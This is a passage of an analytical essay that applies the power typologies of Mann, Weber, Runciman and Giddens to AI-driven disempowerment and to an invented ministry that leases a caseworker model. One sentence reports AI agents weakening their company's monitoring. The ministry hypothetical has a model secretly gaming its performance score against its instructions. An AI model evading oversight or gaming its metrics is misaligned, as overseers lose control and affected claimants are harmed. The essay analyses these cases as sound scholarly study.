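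Another reply, the forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. If AI systems do what their owners want, the income that used to go to workers will go to the owners of capital, and officials will keep their formal authority. The post guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Although the post warns that it is only rough notes, it identifies a real gap in the argument, since a president or the head of an AI company would have the means and a strong motive to avoid losing control.

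The two outcomes might feel much the same, though, to somebody who has no capital and holds no office. Kulveit and colleagues mainly disagree with their critic about who would be left with power, but both sides largely agree that an ordinary employee would have much less of it.

### What people could still withhold

Some workers will stay essential for a while, such as electricians in data centres and technicians in chip factories. They could bargain hard, but there may not be many of them, and they might prefer higher pay for themselves to a better deal for everyone.

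Workers also supply savings. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) presents an economic model of "automation breakaway", the point at which automation can pay for its own expansion. Before that point, it may still rely on workers' savings. The model treats this financial independence separately from what the technology can do and how much human work the economy still uses, so workers could in principle lose their importance as employees but keep it as investors. In practice, savings are harder to withhold than labour. A pension fund seeking the best return will tend to buy shares in AI companies, even if those companies threaten its members' jobs. Savers would have to organise to withhold their money, much as workers had to organise before they could strike.

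The forum post suggests that governments could tax any income AI systems earned and give the money to people. Citizens would then depend on a payment they had no economic means of enforcing. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) therefore urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It compares the danger to that in states that live on oil, but wrongly claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The Saudi government gives its citizens free health care and education, though they don't elect a national parliament. An oil state can be generous to people who have little say in how it is run. Norway, by contrast, was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

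The comparison with Norway suggests that the order of events matters. If Giddens is right that subordinates' influence comes from what their rulers need, voters who wait for clear evidence of a gradual problem may understand it better but be less able to do anything about it. Votes and court rulings need officials to carry them out, and AI might already have replaced those officials. The forum post argues that we can wait, because a gradual problem becomes easier to understand as it develops and AI may help to solve it. This would be good advice if people's ability to respond stayed constant.

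People could also obstruct AI systems by blocking roads to data centres, feeding models false data or refusing to use them. Even someone whose work nobody wants can usually cause trouble, so complete powerlessness, as in Giddens's example of the strait-jacket, remains rare. However, a government has a reason to watch people more closely if they threaten damage, rather than to offer them something as it would if they threatened to stop useful work.

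Rulers and owners who no longer needed people would still need their AI agents to comply. If those agents count as actors in Giddens's sense, the dialectic of control applies to them too. Some of the leverage that employees lost would belong to the agents, and some to whoever could retrain them or switch them off. The OpenAI agents that weakened the company's monitoring in October 2026 had found a way to reduce its control over them, whatever their reasons.

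## Do the four typologies agree when they are applied to the same case?

So far we have applied each typology mostly to its own examples. We applied Weber's idea of party to Anthropic's shares, Runciman's ideological means to experiments on voters, and Giddens's idea of agency to the attack on Hugging Face. If our conclusions differ between typologies, the examples could be the reason. We can rule this out by applying all four typologies to a single invented case.

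### A ministry that leases its caseworkers

A hypothetical ministry with 10,000 benefits officers moves 90% of its casework to a model leased from one firm, and dismisses 9,000 of the officers. The firm keeps the weights and can change the model's behaviour with an update. The ministry would need two years to rehire. All the numbers in this example are invented or follow from invented ones.

Suppose each officer used to decide 500 claims a year. The ministry then handles 5 million claims a year, of which the model decides 4.5 million and the remaining 1,000 officers decide 500,000. If the firm withdrew the model and the ministry rehired at a steady pace, the shortfall would start at 90% of the casework and shrink to nothing over two years. The ministry would receive 10 million claims in that time and leave an average of 45% undecided, creating a backlog of 4.5 million, or nearly 11 months'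 work for the whole original staff. This prospect would strengthen the firm's position in negotiating the next lease, even if the firm didn't mention it.

An update is harder to notice. If it made the model refuse one more claim in every hundred, 45,000 more people a year would be refused a benefit. The ministry could see that refusals had gone up, but it couldn't easily tell whether the cause was the update or a change in who was applying. It wouldn't know which claims the update had affected, and rechecking even 45,000 by hand would take 90 officers a year.

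### Who gained what?

In Mann's terms the firm has gained economic power. The effect on the ministry is less obvious, but Mann's distinction between "despotic" and "infrastructural" power helps. A state's despotic power is the range of things its leaders can do without routine negotiation with groups in society. Its infrastructural power is its capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions there. Mann considers modern democracies weak in despotic power and strong in infrastructural power. One of his examples of how deeply officials reach into everyday life is a decision that somebody isn't eligible for a benefit.

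While the lease runs smoothly, the ministry probably has more infrastructural power than before, since it can apply a new rule to millions of cases overnight. But it now depends on the firm for that power. The feudal state, the weakest of Mann's four types, governed largely through infrastructure that independent magnates, clerics and towns provided by contract and controlled themselves. The ministry has moved some way towards that type in one branch of its work. Mann's categories cover all of this, with the firm holding economic power and the state holding political power.

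In Weber's terms, the firm dominates the ministry through a constellation of interests, as a big bank dominates its borrowers. The dismissed officers have lost their office and its standing, and probably some of the value of their skills on the labour market, so they are worse off in both status and class. The ministry still has legal authority over claimants, but the firm now holds much of the expert knowledge that used to give officials an advantage over their minister. Weber's terms don't fit the middle step, in which one decision by the minister becomes 4.5 million decisions without any official obeying an order.

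Weber's definition of power, as quoted in *The four dimensions of power* (2020), raises a further difficulty because it applies only to actors "within a social relationship". A claimant who loses a benefit because of an update may never have heard of the firm. The sociologist Dennis Wrong counts some cases like this as power, writing in *Forms of Power* that manipulation can occur with no social relation between the two sides and that the person affected may not know the power holder exists. On a strict reading of Weber, the firm could have power over the claimant only indirectly, through its power over the ministry and the ministry's power over the claimant. If the ministry doesn't know what the update did, the firm's power over the ministry is doubtful too.

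Runciman's scheme gives the simplest answer, and it accounts for all the power in the case. The firm has gained economic power. The minister's role keeps its coercive power, such as the power to prosecute fraud, and whatever respect people have for the office. Rustin's *A New Social Evolutionism* explains that Runciman groups roles into "systacts", collective holders of power in production, persuasion or coercion. Runciman preferred the new word to "class" or "status group" because he didn't want to give production an unjustified priority. The officers were a systact that could strike, but they have lost most of their bargaining power to the firm. The firm can probably hold out longer than they could, since it has other customers while most strikers soon need their wages.

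In Giddens's terms, the ministry has exchanged an authoritative resource, its coordination of 9,000 people, for an allocative one, which it uses to keep its command over claimants' life-chances. The firm holds the allocative resource and can itself affect those life-chances through an update. Giddens (1984) defines control as the capability to influence the circumstances in which others act, so the firm has some control over claimants even if they have never heard of it. Only a change of meaning fits neither type of resource. If an update altered what the model counted as "unfit for work", it would change a rule in Giddens's sense, which his wider theory covers under signification.

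The four typologies therefore agree that the firm has gained power, that its gain is at least partly economic or material, and that the officers have lost power. They disagree about whether the firm has direct power over claimants and whether the missing officials leave a gap.

### Changing one fact at a time

If the ministry instead runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it no longer depends on the firm and, in Mann's terms, no longer resembles a feudal state. Its despotic power may be greater than before it used AI, because the minister can change millions of decisions without negotiating with a supplier or a large union. States have taken over private techniques before. Mann notes that the Soviet Union's systems of communication, surveillance and accountancy resembled ones that capitalist companies had pioneered.

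For Mann, Runciman and Giddens, this change transfers the firm's power to the ministry but requires no new category. Weber's scheme fits worse than it did with the lease, because the case no longer includes the constellation of interests between firm and ministry, which was the part that fitted it best. Most of the ministry's staff is now equipment that it owns. The scheme fits slightly better once we count the people who maintain the model. If 40 engineers do this work and nobody else can, they are an administrative staff in Weber's sense, and they could stop the ministry's casework as effectively as thousands of officers once could.

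In a variant of the lease case, the firm ends the lease and sells the service directly to the public. It charges a monthly premium to insure people against illness and unemployment, and its model decides who gets paid. The ministry has 1,000 officers and a growing backlog, so many people who can afford the premium sign up.

Mann lists economic redistribution, which includes protecting the subsistence of people who don't work, among the four most persistent activities of states. The firm has therefore taken on part of a state's job. But Mann also argues that companies, churches and armies can support a state but can't do its work unless they change how they are organised. An insurer can turn away people who are already ill, while a state has to decide what to do about everyone in its territory. As long as the firm serves only paying customers, its power is still economic. If it decided for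 everybody in a region and could make them pay, it would be more like the feudal manors that took over justice and military levies from weak states and became what Mann calls "mini-states".

In Weber's terms, the firm now has class power over its customers, because the market connects them. Runciman would also call the firm's power economic, until it could force people to pay. In Giddens's scheme, however, the firm gains an authoritative resource as soon as it starts organising its customers' life-chances, before it controls any territory or uses any force. This disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Giddens would say that an ordinary employer has authoritative resources too. Mann and Giddens could agree about everything the firm can do and still answer differently if asked whether it had started to govern.

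The last change causes the most trouble. Suppose that under the original lease the model starts approving weak claims from people who seem likely to appeal, because appeals lower its performance score. The ministry's rules and the firm's instructions both forbid this, but nobody notices for a year.

In Weber's sense, neither the firm nor the ministry has exercised power in these decisions, because neither has carried out its will. The claimants have more money, but they did nothing to overcome resistance. Mann would look for an organisation of people behind the change, and there is none. Runciman would look for a role, which the model doesn't have. Giddens defines power as the capacity to intervene and make a difference, which covers the model only if it counts as an actor. Otherwise the model is a faulty resource, like a leaking dam.

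All four typologies can describe the bargaining power that claimants would gain if they found out that threatening to appeal gets results. They are harder to apply to the year before anyone found out, when the model was changing thousands of people's incomes and no person or organisation was directing it.

### The results against the three tests

The table covers the leased model first and mentions the other versions only where they change the answer.

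| Scheme | Does it fit the existing categories? | Can the holder use it without another kind of power? | Does it have its own form of organisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mann | Yes, as economic and political power; a disobedient model fits badly | No, because the state makes the decisions binding | No, the firm is an ordinary company; it could become a mini-state if it ruled a territory |
| Weber | Partly, because no official obeys; the gap is bigger when the ministry runs the model itself | No, because the decisions rest on the ministry's legal authority | No new kind of group appears |
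| Runciman | Yes, mainly as economic power; a disobedient model has no role | No, because enforcing the decisions takes state coercion | The test has no bearing on a list of means |
| Giddens | Yes, if the model is a thing; not if it is an actor | No, because the model affects claimants only through the ministry's authority | The test has no bearing on a list of resources |

All four typologies lead to the same conclusion about independence, mainly because that conclusion depends on the facts of the case. If a private firm announced that someone was entitled to a state pension, nobody would have to pay it. When the firm sells insurance directly, it no longer needs the ministry's authority, but it still needs premiums and courts that enforce its contracts.

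### Why the verdicts differ

The number of categories matters less than one might expect, because an extra category makes a difference only when something in the case crosses its boundary. Removing military power from Mann's list would change nothing in this case, since nobody uses lethal violence. If we removed political power, as Anderson's criticism of Mann would suggest, the events would be the same, but we could no longer ask when the insurer turns into a small state. Giddens has the shortest list and still covers more than Weber's class, status and party, because nearly everything anyone can command is either a thing or a person.

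The theorists also differ in how complete they meant their lists to be. Mann writes that Weber devised his three forms of power as ideal types for particular contexts, "not as universals", and thinks Weber would probably have found Mann's four too limiting. An ideal type is a deliberately simplified model that a researcher compares with real cases, so a poor fit is normal and can be informative. Runciman recognises exactly three kinds of power, and Anderson's review in the London Review of Books compares the role of power in Runciman's sociology to that of energy in physics. A kind of power that fitted none of the categories would therefore count against Runciman's scheme much more than against Weber's.

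It is less clear how much a gap would count against Mann's scheme. Schroeder holds that Mann's types of power are "emergent" and always present in organisations, and not ideal types in Weber's sense, which a researcher imposes on reality. A chapter in *Global Powers* argues instead that Mann's concepts tend to be methodological ideal types. If Mann's sources are only tools for interpretation, the disobedient model is an awkward case with few implications for his scheme. If they are things that have really emerged in history, a case that fitted badly for decades would suggest that something else had emerged.

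Some of the differences disappear once we ask what each theorist is classifying. The four would describe the dismissed officers differently, but their descriptions can all be true. Weber would say that the officers' market position and honour had declined, Runciman that their roles had disappeared, and Giddens that the ministry no longer coordinated their time. Mann would point to a change in how the state organised its reach into society.

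The typologies give different answers to the same question, whether the firm has power over the claimants, partly because they use the word "power" differently. *The four dimensions of power* points out that Weber's German term, *Macht*, has a narrower and more coercive focus than the English "power". Giddens uses the word much more broadly, for the means of getting things done. A silent update gets something done to 45,000 people without overcoming any resistance from them, so it counts as power for Giddens but is doubtful for Weber, and more facts about the update wouldn't settle the matter.

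The assumption that people carry out commands explains most of the remaining disagreement. If the case is changed again so that the firm employs the 9,000 dismissed officers instead of supplying a model, it becomes ordinary outsourcing. The firm still has economic power over the ministry, which could still need two years to replace it. But the gap in Weber's account closes, because there are officials again, and they obey the firm's managers for the usual mixture of reasons. Giddens's question about whether the model is an actor no longer arises. The number of categories, their completeness and the objects they sort can't explain these changes, because they have all stayed the same.

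Outsourcing also shows how an update differs from an order. To refuse one more claim in every hundred, a firm with human officers would have to instruct thousands of them, and some might object, tell a newspaper or quietly ignore the instruction. A firm that uses a model can change the model's weights instead. Wrong's chapter places force and some kinds of manipulation outside social relations, because they involve no interaction between self-conscious subjects. Changing a model's weights seems to belong in the same category, at least if the model isn't self-conscious. The firm has more power over the claimants than before, partly because it no longer has to act through a social relation with its officers.

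Mann's scheme is the least affected by this loss, because he defines infrastructural power as a state's ability to carry out its decisions throughout its territory, without specifying who does the work. Runciman's scheme can also accommodate the loss, although he has people in mind throughout. In *The Theory of Cultural and Social Selection*, roles pass from one holder to the next, so one official can replace another, but that doesn't show that a machine could hold the role. In *The Triumph of Capitalism*, Runciman remarks that states have seldom employed wage-labourers in significant numbers in place of kinsmen, clients, conscripts, vassals or slaves. By that standard, 10,000 salaried benefits officers are already unusual, although the alternatives he lists are all people too.

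Runciman's account of empires depends even more on human staff. In the passage that Heller reproduces in *Runciman on Empire’s improbable perpetuity*, he argues that an imperial centre can't hold its provinces by coercion alone. It needs effective collaboration among viceroys, generals and governors, and it must keep its ideology at least minimally acceptable to the population. If models replaced the governors, the centre would no longer have to win the governors' collaboration, but it would still have to keep its ideology acceptable to the population. Runciman's three headings would still apply, but one of his reasons why empires don't last would be weaker.

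### Can schemes with different purposes be compared?

One could object that the four schemes weren't built to analyse a case like this. Giddens, for example, was criticising Marx's theory of history. Mann was explaining several thousand years of history, so a two-year staffing problem in one ministry is a small test of his scheme.

The theorists themselves, however, treated their work as comparable. Mann arrived at his four sources by comparing Weber with Marx, and Runciman reviewed the result. Giddens thanked Mann for comments on a draft of his 1981 book and said he had tried to meet some of the objections, though he feared Mann would not be fully satisfied. Giddens also says that much of the book argues against "mode of production" as a useful analytical concept, while Runciman later based his classification of societies on modes of production, persuasion and coercion. They can disagree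 about the concept only because they are trying to explain some of the same things.

Translating one scheme into another is possible but takes work. Scott (2020) describes trying to reconcile his own classification with the American sociologist Talcott Parsons's account of how people secure compliance. Parsons identified four mechanisms (inducement, coercion, persuasion and the activation of people's commitment to values) and linked them to media such as money and influence. Scott found Parsons's scheme incomplete and inconsistent and had to reconstruct it before he could use it. The typologies compared here also take work to translate. Mann and Giddens use "authoritative" in different senses, so matching their lists by vocabulary would lead to mistakes.

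The objection does mean that we can't use the table to rank the schemes by how neatly they handle the ministry. It would be fairer to ask what each would lead an investigator to look for. Mann's comparison with feudal states suggests looking at what the firm demands when the lease comes up for renewal. Weber's work on officials suggests finding out who understands the difficult cases. Runciman's theory of selection suggests checking whether other ministries copy the arrangement because it is cheaper, and Giddens's dialectic of control suggests checking whether claimants have found any way to influence the model. An investigator could do all four and compare the answers.

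### Could a broad enough category absorb anything?

A more serious objection is that the test of categories is too easy to pass. If "economic power" means power that comes from having something others want, a firm with a useful model has economic power by definition, and so does almost anyone who has power over someone else. Weber's very wide definition of power has the same problem. Mann makes a similar point about general laws when he says that the only propositions valid in all societies are "utter banalities".

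We can avoid this by saying in advance what would show that a category doesn't apply. If the firm's hold over the ministry is economic, it should weaken when the ministry has alternatives. Suppose the ministry had kept 3,000 officers instead of 1,000 and could rehire at the same pace as before. The backlog after a withdrawal would then be about 2.7 million claims rather than 4.5 million, and the firm ought to get noticeably worse terms. If a rival could take over all the work within a week, the firm's special hold should nearly disappear. If the firm got its way just as easily in either situation, "economic" would be the wrong description, and we would have to look for another explanation, such as friends in the cabinet or a secret about the minister.

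Some of the theorists' categories are already narrow. Mann's military power requires lethal violence, and his political power requires a territory. Runciman's ideological power is more at risk of absorbing anything that is neither money nor force. If the 1,000 remaining officers hardly ever overturn the model's decisions, they may be deferring to it, which could be classed as ideological power, or they may be too busy to check. The ministry could test this by giving them time to check. Deference would be a reasonable explanation if they still accepted everything, but if they began to overturn decisions, the workload had been the cause.

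Weber's account could also cover the model if we said that the model "obeys" whenever its output matches its instructions, as a thermostat does. But we could then no longer distinguish a staff that might refuse an unlawful order from one that will carry out whatever instructions were in its last update. That difference would matter a great deal to a minister who wanted to cut off political opponents' benefits.
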